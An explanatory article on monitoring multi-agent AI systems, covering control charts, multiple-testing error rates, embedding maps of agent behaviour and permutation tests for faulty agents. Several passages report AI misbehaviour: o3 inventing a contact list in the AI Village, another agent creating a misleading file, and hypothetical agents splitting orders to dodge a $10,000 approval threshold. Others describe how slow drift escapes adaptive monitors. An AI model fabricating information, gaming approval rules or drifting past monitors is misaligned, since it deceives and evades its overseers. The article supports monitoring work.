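# Monitoring a multi-agent AI system as a whole or agent by agent, and the multiple-testing problem in finding a faulty agent

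## Monitoring many agents at once: the terms and the basic problem

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange information or act in a shared environment. The agents are usually language models with tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that places orders. Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, define an agent as something whose behaviour can change when its tools, underlying model or environment changes. Other agents are part of that environment, so one agent's mistakes can become another's inputs.

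The operator of such a system wants to know when it goes wrong, and usually also which agent to repair. The evidence for both is noisy, so any statistical test on it has some chance of raising a false alarm. That chance can be very small for a single test, but when the operator runs one test per agent on hundreds or thousands of agents, the small chances add up and false alarms become routine. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem.

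### Three questions about one fault

Suppose a company buys machine parts through three agents. A search agent reads suppliers' web pages and writes prices into a shared file, a planning agent reads the file and decides what to buy and from whom, and an ordering agent places the orders. One supplier then starts quoting prices per box of ten. The search agent copies the new figures into the file as if they were prices per piece, so the supplier looks ten times as expensive as it is. The planning agent switches to a worse supplier, the ordering agent places the orders, and weeks later the company notices it has overpaid.

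Detection means deciding that something in the system has changed or gone wrong. A weekly record of the average price paid per part would probably be enough for that.

Localisation means deciding which agent or agents changed, and in this example the answer depends on the test. In live operation, all three agents behave differently from before, since the orders now go elsewhere. But if the operator gives the planning agent a saved copy of an old price file, it makes the same choices as before. Even the search agent would behave as before if given a saved copy of the old web page, because only the page has changed. Bridgeford and Helm acknowledge a similar limit in their own tests, which can show that an agent's observable behaviour has shifted but not whether the model, the database, the tools or the environment is responsible.

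Attribution means naming the agent or step responsible for a known failure. The planning agent contributed to the failure by accepting a tenfold price rise without querying it, though most people would name the search agent. The planning agent would have done the same on its first day, so no test for change could flag it for that. An agent can also change without causing harm, as when it gets a better model. Attribution therefore needs a different kind of evidence, about which agent passed what to which. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, uses a separate language-model agent for attribution. Its instructions are to name the agent that first introduced the anomaly, with a warning that the agent whose output shows the anomaly may not be the source.

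The statistics of change detection similarly separates detecting a change from localising it. The data come in streams, each a series of measurements over time, and an operator can treat each agent as one stream. The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) distinguishes a single change that affects one or more streams at about the same time from separate changes in separate streams. In the second case, a change may require action in only one stream, and the operator then has to know which one.

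### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can usually at least put questions to an agent and read the answers. In the black-box setting it can do only this, because the agent's internal workings are out of reach, perhaps because another company owns them. Working in this setting, Bridgeford and Helm put the same set of test queries to an agent at two times, turn the answers into vectors of numbers, and test the hypothesis that the answers follow the same probability distribution at both times. In their study of simulated members of the US Congress, each agent answered each question 25 times at every time point. The repeats are necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and a monitor has to know how large this ordinary variation is before it can attribute a difference to a change in the agent.

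An agent may answer test queries well and still do its real work badly. An operator with more access can record that work directly by logging the messages between agents, their tool calls and what they write to memory. *LumiMAS*, for instance, logs an event whenever an agent starts or finishes, with the agent's identifier and data about it. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) use only queries and responses in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, but they expect that tool calls, memory writes or reasoning traces might reveal a hostile agent's slow drift earlier. They also think that being able to observe agents but not query them may greatly restrict what a monitor can detect.

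The remaining source is task outcomes. They are closest to the harm the operator cares about, but they come late and often reflect the work of the whole team. The overspending on machine parts, for example, is an outcome of all three agents together.

The monitor has to reduce its raw data, whatever kind it collects, to numbers that a test can use. At each round of measurement, called a check, it computes either one number for the whole system or one for each agent, and compares each number with what was normal before.

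### The three-sigma control chart

The simplest such comparison is a century old. Walter Shewhart of the Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the modern control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, according to NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute. A control chart is a plot of a statistic over time with limits, and a value outside the limits raises an alarm. The limits come from the baseline, the past observations that show normal behaviour. From these the operator computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of ordinary spread, and draws the limits at

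μ − kσ and μ + kσ, most often with k = 3.

If the average price per part has been 10 dollars with a standard deviation of 20 cents, the three-sigma limits are 9.40 and 10.60 dollars, and a week with an average of 10.70 dollars raises an alarm.

When nothing is wrong and the statistic follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of a value outside the limits is 2(1 − Φ(k)), where Φ(k) is the share of a standard normal distribution below k. For k = 3, this is about 0.0027 per check, or 27 in 10,000.

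That figure assumes that the operator knows μ and σ, when in practice a finite baseline supplies only estimates. Helm and colleagues give the exact rate for a baseline of w independent, normally distributed observations:

P( |t| > k √(w/(w + 1)) ),

where t follows Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails. With a long baseline the rate returns to 0.0027. With only 20 past observations it comes to nearly 0.009, more than three times as much. Data that are not normal can move it further, in either direction. So 0.0027 is a convenient reference value, and a real system of language-model agents may well do worse. Whether the baseline should stay fixed or move along with the system is a separate choice.

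A process whose values stay inside the limits may also be performing badly. In the handbook, "in control" means only that the process is statistically predictable, even if its average level is unacceptable. The planning agent that never queries a price is in control in this sense because its behavior is consistent.

### False alarms, power and the error rates

For a single chart there are two probabilities to keep apart. The false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm at a check when nothing has changed:

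α = P(alarm | no change).

Power is the chance of an alarm when there really is a change:

1 − β = P(alarm | change),

where β is the chance of missing it. Power depends on the size of the change. On a three-sigma chart with normal data, a shift of three standard deviations raises an alarm at half of all checks, while a shift of one standard deviation does so at only about 2.3% of them.

Both probabilities translate into waiting times. The average run length (ARL) is the expected time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed:

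ARL = E∞[T],

where T is the time of the first alarm and the subscript ∞ stands for a change that never comes. If the checks are independent, the ARL is 1/α, which for the three-sigma chart gives 1/0.0027, or about 370 checks. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives the matching formula for a real change, 1/(1 − β). The three-sigma shift thus takes two checks to find on average, and the one-sigma shift about 44. Halme and Koivunen trace this slowness to the design of Shewhart's rule, which looks only at the latest value and forgets the earlier ones. The ARL is an average and conceals a wide spread. In a healthy system there is an even chance that the first false alarm comes within 257 checks.

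With many agents, a single probability no longer describes the monitor's errors. Let R be the number of agents the monitor flags at a given check, and V the number it flags wrongly. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) sets out the three usual ways to summarise V.

- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the monitor wrongly flags at least one agent: FWER = P(V ≥ 1).
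- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of the flagged agents that it flags wrongly, counted as zero when it flags none: FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].
- The per-family error rate (PFER) is the expected number of wrongly flagged agents: PFER = E[V].

If the monitor flags five agents and one of them is healthy, then V is 1, R is 5 and the false share is one fifth. The FDR is the average of that share over many checks. The FDR is never larger than the FWER, which is never larger than the PFER. When no agent has changed, every flag is false, so the FDR equals the FWER.

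The most useful error rate for an operator depends on what a flag triggers. If one flag stops the whole system, the FWER is the natural measure, because a single false flag causes an unnecessary shutdown. If an engineer spends an hour on each flag, the PFER gives the expected number of wasted hours. The FDR suits a queue of flagged agents that someone will inspect anyway, where a few healthy agents do little harm as long as most of the others are faulty.

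### What happens without a correction

Now give every agent its own three-sigma chart and change nothing else. Suppose that all the agents are healthy, that their statistics are normal, and that they are independent of each other and from one check to the next. One agent stays inside its limits with probability 0.9973. A hundred agents all stay inside with probability 0.9973^100, which is about 0.76. The chance of at least one false flag at a check is therefore

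1 − 0.9973^100 ≈ 0.24.

Going from one chart to a hundred cuts the mean wait for a false flag from about 370 checks to about 4. With hourly checks, the operator would get a false flag about every four hours instead of about every fifteen days.

| Agents | Expected false flags per check (PFER) | Chance of at least one (FWER) | Mean wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.27% | 370 checks |
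| 10 | 0.027 | 2.7% | 37 checks |
| 100 | 0.27 | 24% | 4.2 checks |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 93% | 1.1 checks |
| 10,000 | 27 | almost 100% | 1 check |

Maghsoodloo's university course notes on quality control give the same figure for one chart on a production line, about 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, which is tolerable when the samples arrive over months. An operator of 10,000 agents gets about 27 false alarms at every check. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that OpenAI ran a system of this size, with roughly 10,000 agents working simultaneously on one mathematical problem.

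Flags also become weaker evidence of a fault as the number of agents grows. If one agent is faulty, with a shift of three standard deviations, its chart flags it at half of all checks. With one such agent among 100, the FDR is about 18%, which an operator might accept. With one among 10,000, it is about 98%. When the faulty agent is flagged then, about 27 healthy ones are listed with it, and nothing in the list distinguishes it from them. Repeating the check helps, since the faulty agent will keep returning to the list while the healthy ones mostly change from check to check, but the fault continues in the meantime.

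Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, as the agents influence each other by definition. The expected number of false flags is the same without it. If each healthy agent has a 0.0027 chance of a false flag, 10,000 of them produce 27 on average, however closely they are linked. The links change how the flags bunch. If 100 agents always moved in step, they would all raise false flags together or not at all, and the FWER would be that of one agent, 0.27%. If their false flags never coincided, the FWER would be 27%. Linked agents can therefore produce long quiet periods and then a burst of false flags, which an operator could easily mistake for a real fault that is spreading.

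Wider limits on every chart would reduce false flags, but they would also reduce power. Operators and researchers have three main ways to deal with this. System-level monitoring tests one summary of all the agents at each check, so the false-alarm probability stays that of a single test however many agents there are, but an alarm does not show which agent is faulty. Agent-level monitoring tests each agent separately, so every flag identifies a particular agent, and uses a statistical correction to limit false flags. In the third approach, operators search the record for the agent or step responsible only after a system-level alarm or a failed task.

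## The case for monitoring the system as a whole

A chart of a single summary of the whole system has the false-alarm rate of one test, however many agents there are. An operator can therefore add agents without widening the chart's limits and missing more changes as a result.

A summary of all the agents can also be more sensitive to a shared change than a chart of any one agent. Suppose 100 agents all shift by half a standard deviation in the same direction, perhaps because a supplier has updated the model they share. Each agent's own three-sigma chart then raises an alarm at about 0.6% of checks, compared with 0.27% when nothing has shifted. If the agents' ordinary fluctuations are independent, their average has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single agent. The same shift is therefore five standard deviations of the average, and a three-sigma chart of the average raises an alarm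 at about 98% of checks.

This advantage shrinks quickly when the agents fluctuate together. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of agents, the shift is only 1.5 standard deviations of the average, and the alarm rate falls to about 7%. Averaging also makes a single faulty agent harder to detect, because the healthy agents dilute its shift.

### Failures that no single agent shows

Some failures lie in how the agents work together, and testing each agent separately may not reveal them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organisations that control all the agents they use.

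One of their examples is a retailer with two agents. The company judges the first by how often products are in stock and the second by how little money is tied up in unsold goods. The first agent orders three months of buffer stock, and the second delays the orders to save cash. When the first then marks every order as critical, the second requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts, runs out of some goods and has too much of others, while both agents meet their targets.

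This failure would show up in a chart of the company's profit but not in charts of the two agents' targets. That difference depends partly on what the operator measures. Tests of each agent's behaviour would probably detect the first agent's sudden run of orders for $9,999, and might well flag the second agent too, but the operator would still have to work out that the fault lay in the pair of targets.

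The follow-up report *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

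The false belief persisted because it was in the shared files, where a monitor of any one agent might not have looked. But the failure started with one agent, and the Village eventually banned o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information. The 2026 report says that many multi-agent failures are single-agent errors that spread or grow. It also cites a finding that roughly one in three multi-agent failures came from miscoordination between agents. Together, these suggest that collective failures are common enough to need their own monitor, but that this monitor would leave much of the work of finding faulty agents undone.

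The operator can also miss a collective failure by dividing the monitoring among several teams. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 45 customer-service agents in three groups of 15, for general support, technical problems and accounts. A separate team monitors each group and investigates when a measure is more than two standard deviations from normal. Customers whose problem is partly technical and partly about billing start moving back and forth between the groups, and five agents handle a case that should need one or two. General support sends the technical group 13% of its cases instead of 12%, which is 1.1 standard deviations above normal. The technical group's measure is 1.3 above and the accounts group looks normal, so no team investigates. In the pooled data, the pattern of transfers is 4.2 standard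 deviations from normal.

The numbers are invented and not quite consistent. In the scenario, 8,100 of 45,000 weekly contacts circulate, each starting with a transfer from general support to the technical group, but 13% of 45,000 is only 5,850. The example still shows where the extra sensitivity comes from. The pooled analysis follows each customer from one agent to the next. No group's own records contain that path, so adding up the three teams' existing measures would not have recovered it.

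*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes 220 runs of a working but unfinished agent system for a financial audit task, using synthetic documents and monitors of different scope. Monitors that looked within a single run found many minor defects, which were much the same each time. Monitors that compared runs found fewer defects but rated 24% of them critical, and a monitor of the system's structure found in every run the same fault in how the parts were joined. The wider monitors found faults that the narrow ones missed, although these scopes do not correspond exactly to system level and agent level. The system had known integration defects, so the results may be weak evidence about a mature one.

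A system-level monitor can also miss collective failures if the harm does not affect its summary. Boston and colleagues warn that a system with 87% average accuracy may do well on routine tasks and fail unpredictably on the complex ones, where most of the risk is. In another example from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss a new kind of fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence. Any summary of the agents' verdicts would look normal, and only the losses or a human audit would reveal the problem.

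### Placing the agents on a map

Profit and customer transfers are ready-made summaries. For agents that answer all kinds of questions there may be no such number, and Helm and colleagues construct one from the answers themselves. Their method needs only black-box access. (Tests of single agents can work this way as well, so this is an advantage over monitors that need internal data, and not over agent-level monitoring as such.)

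At each check, the monitor puts the same M queries to each of N agents and collects r answers to each query. An embedding function g, itself a trained model, turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor then averages the r lists:

x(n, m, t) = (1/r) · [g(a₁) + … + g(aᵣ)],

where a₁ to aᵣ are the answers of agent n to query m at time t. Stacking these averages for all M queries gives a table X(n, t), which describes how agent n was answering at time t.

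Next the monitor compares every such table with every other, across agents and across times:

D[(n, t), (n′, t′)] = (1/M) · ‖X(n, t) − X(n′, t′)‖.

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries in the two tables. Five agents at 300 time points give 1,500 tables, so the distance matrix has 1,500 rows and 1,500 columns. It includes the distance between two agents on the same day and the distance between an agent today and the same agent last month.

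The third step turns the distances into positions. It assigns each agent at each time a point ψ(n, t) in a space of few dimensions, chosen to make the distances between points match the matrix as closely as possible:

minimise Σ ( ‖ψ(n, t) − ψ(n′, t′)‖ − D[(n, t), (n′, t′)] )²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. The usual technique is classical multidimensional scaling, which can also reconstruct a map of a country from a table of distances between its cities. The resulting space is called the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS), and Bridgeford and Helm introduced it. On this map an agent is a moving dot. Agents that answer alike are close together, and an agent whose answers change moves.

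The map depends on which queries the agents are given. Bridgeford and Helm put three sets of 100 questions to their simulated members of Congress. With questions on public health, the agents' positions shifted in a pattern centred on the first two years of Covid-19. The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant with questions on general politics, and absent with questions on sweets and chocolate. An operator therefore has to guess in advance which subjects a fault would affect.

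Querying is also the most resource-intensive part of the method. Each check involves only one test but needs N × M × r answers. The Congress study needed 247,500 answers (99 × 100 × 25) per topic and time point, which took about three hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For their simulations of more than 100 agents, Helm and colleagues queried a fixed panel of 100.

### Reducing the system to one point

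The map still has a dot for every agent. To get a single summary, Helm and colleagues apply the same idea again, this time to whole sets of dots. They measure how much the agents' positions at one time differ from those at another:

Δ(t, t′) = δ( {ψ(1, t), …, ψ(N, t)}, {ψ(1, t′), …, ψ(N, t′)} ),

where δ is some measure of dissimilarity between two sets of points. They then look for one point φ(t) per time whose distances match these:

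minimise Σ ( ‖φ(t) − φ(t′)‖ − Δ(t, t′) )².

The iso-mirror is the path of φ(t). If two of its points are close together, the system as a whole was in a similar state at those two times.

For example, suppose three agents on a one-dimensional map are at 0, 1 and 2 on Monday, at 0.1, 1 and 2.1 on Tuesday, and at 1, 2 and 3 on Wednesday. With Euclidean distance as δ, Monday and Tuesday are √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) apart, or about 0.14. Monday and Wednesday are 1.73 apart, and Tuesday and Wednesday are 1.62 apart. Three points on a line at about 0, 0.1 and 1.7 reproduce these distances quite well. This reduces nine positions to three numbers, one for each day, and still shows the jump on Wednesday clearly.

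The choice of δ determines which collective changes the chart can show. If a hundred agents begin to copy one another, the dots may move closer together while their average position stays the same. A dissimilarity that compares the spread or shape of the whole set would detect this change, which a comparison of averages alone would miss.

The idea comes from the study of networks that change over time. In *Euclidean mirrors and dynamics in network time series*, Athreya, Lubberts and colleagues (2022) represented a series of networks as a curve in a space of few dimensions. In *Euclidean mirrors and first-order changepoints in network time series*, Chen, Lubberts and colleagues (2024) used such curves to find when a change occurred. They note that the curve depends on the chosen dissimilarity and number of dimensions. They also call for a better understanding of how errors build up in isomap,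 a technique that measures distance along a curve instead of straight across. Helm and colleagues also use isomap, so the exact false-alarm rates of the charts in section one should not be assumed to hold for the iso-mirror without a test.

In the last step, the monitor computes a single number S(t) from φ(t), such as the length of φ(t) or the distance it has moved since the previous check, and tracks S(t) on an ordinary control chart. The chart's limits come from the mean and standard deviation of S over a window W of past checks.

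As described, the method suits analysis after the event better than live monitoring. It fits both maps to all times at once, so the position of Monday's point depends partly on what happened on Friday. For live use, Helm and colleagues propose fixing the coordinates with data from a reference period and placing new observations on that map. A fault already present in the reference period would then distort the map used for all later monitoring.

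### Fixed and adaptive baselines

The operator still has to choose the window. A fixed baseline sets the limits from an initial period, W = {1, …, T₀}, and does not change them. An adaptive baseline recalculates them from the latest w values, W = {t − w, …, t − 1}, so they follow changes in the system.

Helm and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitoring on a simulated system of five agents, each a small language model (OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini) with its own memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers, and each of the other ten had a 4% chance of getting a new correct answer at every step. Each agent started with the answers to eight fixed and two changing questions. It received updates for those two and had to learn everything else from the other agents. At every step, each agent picked another at random and asked it five questions, favouring the questions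 it had gone longest without asking.

In the simulation, the iso-mirror settled at a fixed point when the agents gave no preference to recent memories and did not replace answers they already had. Their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, the share of those questions on which each agent received updates. When the agents preferred recent memories and stored new answers, they did much better on these questions, and the iso-mirror kept moving. The healthy system was therefore the one that kept moving on the chart. A control chart would have shown the first system as stable, although its knowledge was out of date.

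For the system that learned, a fixed baseline with limits set from steps 100 to 300 did not work. After step 300, the iso-mirror drifted below the old mean and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although no agent had gone wrong. An adaptive baseline of 200 steps followed the drift, and the values stayed mostly within its limits. Helm and colleagues show this in only a single run, but the problem applies to any system that moves away from its starting point for good. Limits drawn around that starting point will eventually raise alarms at most checks, and the operator will learn to ignore them.

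The adaptive chart could still catch an abrupt fault. When one of the five agents suddenly began answering many questions with a fixed irrelevant phrase, the iso-mirror jumped and crossed the three-sigma limits several times in a row. But one agent was a fifth of this system, so the result is little evidence of how well the chart would detect one faulty agent among thousands.

### How a lasting shift becomes normal

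The moving window that prevents false alarms also limits how long a real change remains visible. Suppose the statistic shifts by δ at some check and stays at its new level. After j more checks, j of the w values in the window come from the shifted system, so the mean of the window has moved by (j/w)δ. The gap between a new value and that mean is then, on average,

(1 − j/w) · δ,

which reaches zero when j = w. By then the window contains only values from after the shift. Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm probability is then exactly what it was before, provided the shift changed only the level of the statistic and not its spread.

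In practice the alarms fade much sooner. A window that mixes old and new values has a larger spread than either kind alone, approximately

√( σ² + (j/w)(1 − j/w) · δ² ),

so the limits widen while the gap closes. The approximation that Helm and colleagues use for this period leaves out the widening. With a window of 200 checks and a shift of three standard deviations, the chance of an alarm is 50% at the first check, about 9% after 20 checks and about 0.4% after 50. An operator who investigates the first alarm loses little by this, because the chance of at least one alarm in the first ten checks is about 99%. But one who waits to see whether the alarms continue will probably see them stop, and may conclude that the system has recovered.

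An adaptive baseline can absorb gradual harmful change in the same way. A fixed baseline would eventually reveal such a change, but it also reveals ordinary learning, and the two can look the same on the chart. Helm and colleagues call this the learning-security tradeoff and conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift.

Helm and colleagues have proved much less than the conjecture. Their results cover only adaptive charts of this kind, and assume that the values from a healthy system are independent and all follow one distribution, which is not true even in their own simulation. The conflict does extend to some more sophisticated charts, such as the CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations over many checks and so is better at finding small lasting shifts. With a moving baseline, it too stops detecting a shift once the window has filled.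 With a fixed baseline, it adds up the changes from ordinary learning until it raises an alarm. Helm and colleagues suggest running both types of adaptive chart together, since one may detect a change that the other misses.

An operator can probably ease the conflict further by giving the monitor information from outside the system. In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend periodically checking the facts that agents rely on against an external source. In the simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had answers that never changed. The monitor can recognise a wrong answer to one of those without a baseline, however slowly the agents came to give it. For questions whose answers do change, someone has to keep the reference answers up to date, and many of the judgements that companies delegate to agents have no agreed answer to compare with.

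Even when the iso-mirror raises a correct alarm, the operator must still search the whole system for the cause, as Helm and colleagues acknowledge. But the TDKPS map contains each agent's path, and Bridgeford and Helm have used it to build a test for single agents. Helm and colleagues think that a separate adaptive chart for each agent's path might identify a hostile agent more directly, but they expect such charts to have the same conflict between learning and security, as well as a multiple-testing problem.

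## The case for testing each agent

An operator has to decide which agent is faulty before repairing, restarting or removing it. The organisers of the AI Village could ban o3 because they knew it was the agent that kept inventing information. Without that knowledge, an operator has to stop the whole system or let the fault continue.

A fault confined to one agent is also clearest in that agent's own record. If one of 100 agents shifts by three standard deviations, its three-sigma chart raises an alarm at half of all checks. The average of the 100 agents moves by only 0.03 of one agent's standard deviation. Even if the agents fluctuate independently, that is 0.3 standard deviations of the average, so a chart of the average raises an alarm at about 0.4% of checks. The mean wait for an alarm is then about 250 checks, not much shorter than the mean wait of 370 checks for a false alarm in a healthy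 system.

### Comparing an agent with its earlier self

Bridgeford and Helm built their test for single agents on the TDKPS map, where each agent at each time is a point. The test statistic is the distance an agent has moved between two times, t and t′:

δ(n) = ‖ψ(n, t) − ψ(n, t′)‖.

The test uses a permutation to estimate how large a distance ordinary variation alone would produce. If the agent has not changed, the date on each answer is arbitrary, so shuffling the dates should produce distances similar to the observed one. The procedure has four steps.

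1. Fit the map to all agents and times, and measure δ(n).
2. For each query, pool the agent's answers from both times and deal them out again at random, as many to each time as before.
3. Average the shuffled answers, recompute the agent's distances to all the other points, place its two shuffled versions on the original map, and measure the distance between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times and compute the p-value,

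p = (1 + number of shuffled distances at least as large as δ(n)) / (1 + B).

A small p-value means that shuffling the answers between the two times rarely gives a distance as large as the real one. Suppose there is one query with three answers at each time, and the embedding turns them into the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at the first time and 7, 8 and 9 at the second. The averages are 2 and 8, so the distance is 6. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and only the real division and its mirror image give a distance that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, although the two sets of answers do not overlap. With 25 answers at each time, there are more than 10¹⁴ divisions per query, so the number of divisions no longer keeps the p-value this high.

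Step 3 keeps the coordinates of the original map, which Bridgeford and Helm call a fixed basis. If the test fitted a new map after every shuffle, an influential agent could change the map, even its number of dimensions, and the shuffled distances would not be comparable with the real one.

The null hypothesis is that the whole distribution of answers stays the same, but the map uses only their averages. So the test probably has little power to detect an agent that becomes more erratic while its average answer stays the same.

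### Power and false rejections in simulation

Bridgeford and Helm simulated populations in which about half the agents changed between two times. The change was less than a twentieth as strong as the noise, and they tested for it at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. With ten queries and 25 answers to each, power rose from 55% in a population of two agents to 90% in a population of 100. The extra agents make the map more stable, so random error displaces each point less, even though they provide no new data about the agent under test.

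Each additional agent strengthens the tests of the others, which is an unusual advantage when monitoring many agents, but correcting for the number of tests may remove it. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of agents, so each of 100 agents would have to pass a test at 0.05%. If the statistic were normally distributed, power would fall from 90% to about 36% with 100 agents, and from 55% to about 43% with two. These figures are rough because the real statistic is a distance and not normal, but they suggest that the correction could cancel the whole gain.

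More data about each agent also increased the test's power, which passed 90% with 25 queries and came close to 100% with about 60 answers per query. Even with only five agents, the map-based test had nearly four times the power of an alternative that examined each query separately and then combined the p-values.

The simulations also varied how many queries a change affected. When a change affected about one query in 20, the test detected it 8% of the time, hardly more often than it flagged unchanged agents. When the same change affected all 20 queries, the test detected it 93% of the time. Bridgeford and Helm then enlarged the change on the single query until it equaled the total change across all 20, and the detection rate returned to 92%. A search agent that has only begun to misread prices per box might therefore pass a broad questionnaire, while a few questions about box prices would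 expose the fault.

The test flagged 5–10% of unchanged agents instead of the nominal 5%. Shuffling one agent's answers changes its distances to all the others, and the test uses those same distances to place the agent on the map. Bridgeford and Helm remove this link by fitting the map with a random half of each agent's answers and running the permutation test on the other half. The false-rejection rate then comes close to 5%, but each half contains less information. Their comparison used 25 agents and ten queries.

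| Answers per query at each time | Power, original test | Power, split sample | False rejections, original test | False rejections, split sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 68% | 7–10% | 4–5% |
| 20 | 91% | 78% | 7% | 5% |
| 50 | 97% | 94% | 7% | 5–6% |

With 50 answers, the split reduces power by only about 3.5 percentage points, but the operator has to collect twice as many answers as in the Congress study. Collecting more answers without splitting them did not help much here, since the original test still flagged 7% of unchanged agents.

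### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

For a test on real data, Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents from one small language model, Ministral-8B, and gave each a database of tweets by a different member of Congress who had served continuously from 2016 to 2025. They questioned every agent at 14 dates, the ends of the first and third quarters of each year from 2018 to 2024. For each question, the agent received its member's two most relevant tweets up to that date and answered as the member. The underlying model stayed the same, so lasting changes in an agent's answers had to come from the tweets.

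Comparing the three query sets helps separate possible causes of a change. A general drift in how politicians write should also appear in the questions about sweets, and ordinary political change should appear in the questions on general politics. Neither would easily explain a change that is strongest on public health and closest to the pandemic.

For each of the 13 intervals between successive times, Bridgeford and Helm tested every agent and plotted the distribution of the 99 p-values. If no agent had changed and the test were exact, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Small p-values were more common than that with all three query sets, including the one about sweets. With the public health queries, the four intervals with the greatest excess of small p-values were the four that ended in the first two years of Covid-19.

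They then ranked the intervals by the average distance the agents had moved, and compared that ranking with a ranking by closeness to April 2021, the middle of those two years. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.51 for public health (p = 0.014), 0.34 for general politics (p = 0.11) and 0.01 for sweets (p = 0.956).

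This is good evidence that the distances on the map reflect real events. The contrast with general politics is weaker than it looks, because it rests on 13 intervals and Bridgeford and Helm do not test the difference between 0.51 and 0.34. The finding also averages over all 99 agents, so it shows when the population moved but not which agents did. There was no independent list of agents whose views had changed to check individual flags against. The simulations remain the main evidence for how accurately the test identifies individual agents.

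The results for sweets point to a difficulty that fixed baselines also have. Helm and colleagues object that comparing two points in time flags any natural drift. Bridgeford and Helm suggest a burn-in period in which the monitor estimates each agent's normal rate of change, so that it later flags only unusual changes. They have not yet built such a test.

### How many healthy agents the tests would flag

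Bridgeford and Helm do not correct for multiple testing across the 99 agents, in either the main text or the appendices. They do not need a correction for their conclusions, because they compare whole distributions of p-values and do not identify any particular agent as faulty. An operator who used the same tests to choose agents for repair would need one.

Testing 99 agents over 13 intervals requires 1,287 tests per query set. If nothing had changed, a test with an exact 5% false-rejection rate would wrongly flag agents about 64 times, and one with the 10% rate that the simulations sometimes reached would do so about 129 times. These rates correspond to about five and ten healthy agents flagged per interval, and using three query sets would triple the number. If the tests were independent, the chance of no false flags among the 99 tests in an interval would be about 0.6% at the 5% rate.

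Under the Bonferroni correction, the operator would flag an agent only if its p-value were at most 0.05/99, or about 0.000505. But p cannot be lower than 1/(1 + B), its value when no shuffled distance reaches the real one. Bridgeford and Helm used 1,000 permutations in most of their simulations (they do not give the number for the Congress study), which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/1,001, or about 0.000999. This is above the corrected threshold, so a test with 1,000 permutations could never flag any of the 99 agents, however badly one had gone wrong.

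Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, give the general rule. A single test at level α needs at least 1/α − 1 permutations, and M tests with the Bonferroni correction need at least M/α − 1 each. For one interval in the Congress study that is

99/0.05 − 1 = 1,979

permutations per agent, or 195,921 for all 99. To correct for all 1,287 tests together, the operator would need 25,739 permutations per test and about 33 million in total.

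Fischer and colleagues point out that the same minimum number of permutations usually applies under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction that limits the false discovery rate. Only one agent may have changed, and the procedure then holds that agent to the Bonferroni level. With 1,000 permutations, it could flag two of the 99 agents if both had the smallest possible p-value, but it could never flag one alone, even though testing each agent should work best when only one is faulty.

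The permutations reuse the monitor's existing answers, so they require computing time but no further queries. By Bridgeford and Helm's formulas, each permutation in a study of this size takes on the order of 100 million operations, mostly to recompute distances. One interval with 1,979 permutations per agent then takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, which is manageable on a graphics processor. The computation becomes a problem as agents are added, because more agents mean more tests, more permutations per test and a larger map for each permutation. With 10,000 agents, the same formulas give about six million times as many operations.

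Fischer and colleagues avoid most of that work by drawing no more permutations for a test once its outcome is clear. With the minimum of 1,979 permutations, a single shuffled distance as large as the real one rules out a flag, so the monitor can move on to the next agent. In an exact test, an unchanged agent reaches that point after about eight permutations on average. If one of the 99 agents had changed, the whole interval would take roughly 2,800 permutations instead of 195,921, with the same flags.

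The minimum of 1,979 permutations is not always enough. If an agent's true p-value is 0.0003, well below the Bonferroni level, there is still a 45% chance that at least one shuffled distance will be larger than the observed one, and the test will then miss the agent. More permutations reduce that risk but do not correct the excess of false rejections, which Bridgeford and Helm measured only at the 5% level. A test that flags 7% of unchanged agents instead of 5% might be off by a much larger factor at 0.05%, so an operator would need far larger simulations before relying on the corrected flags.

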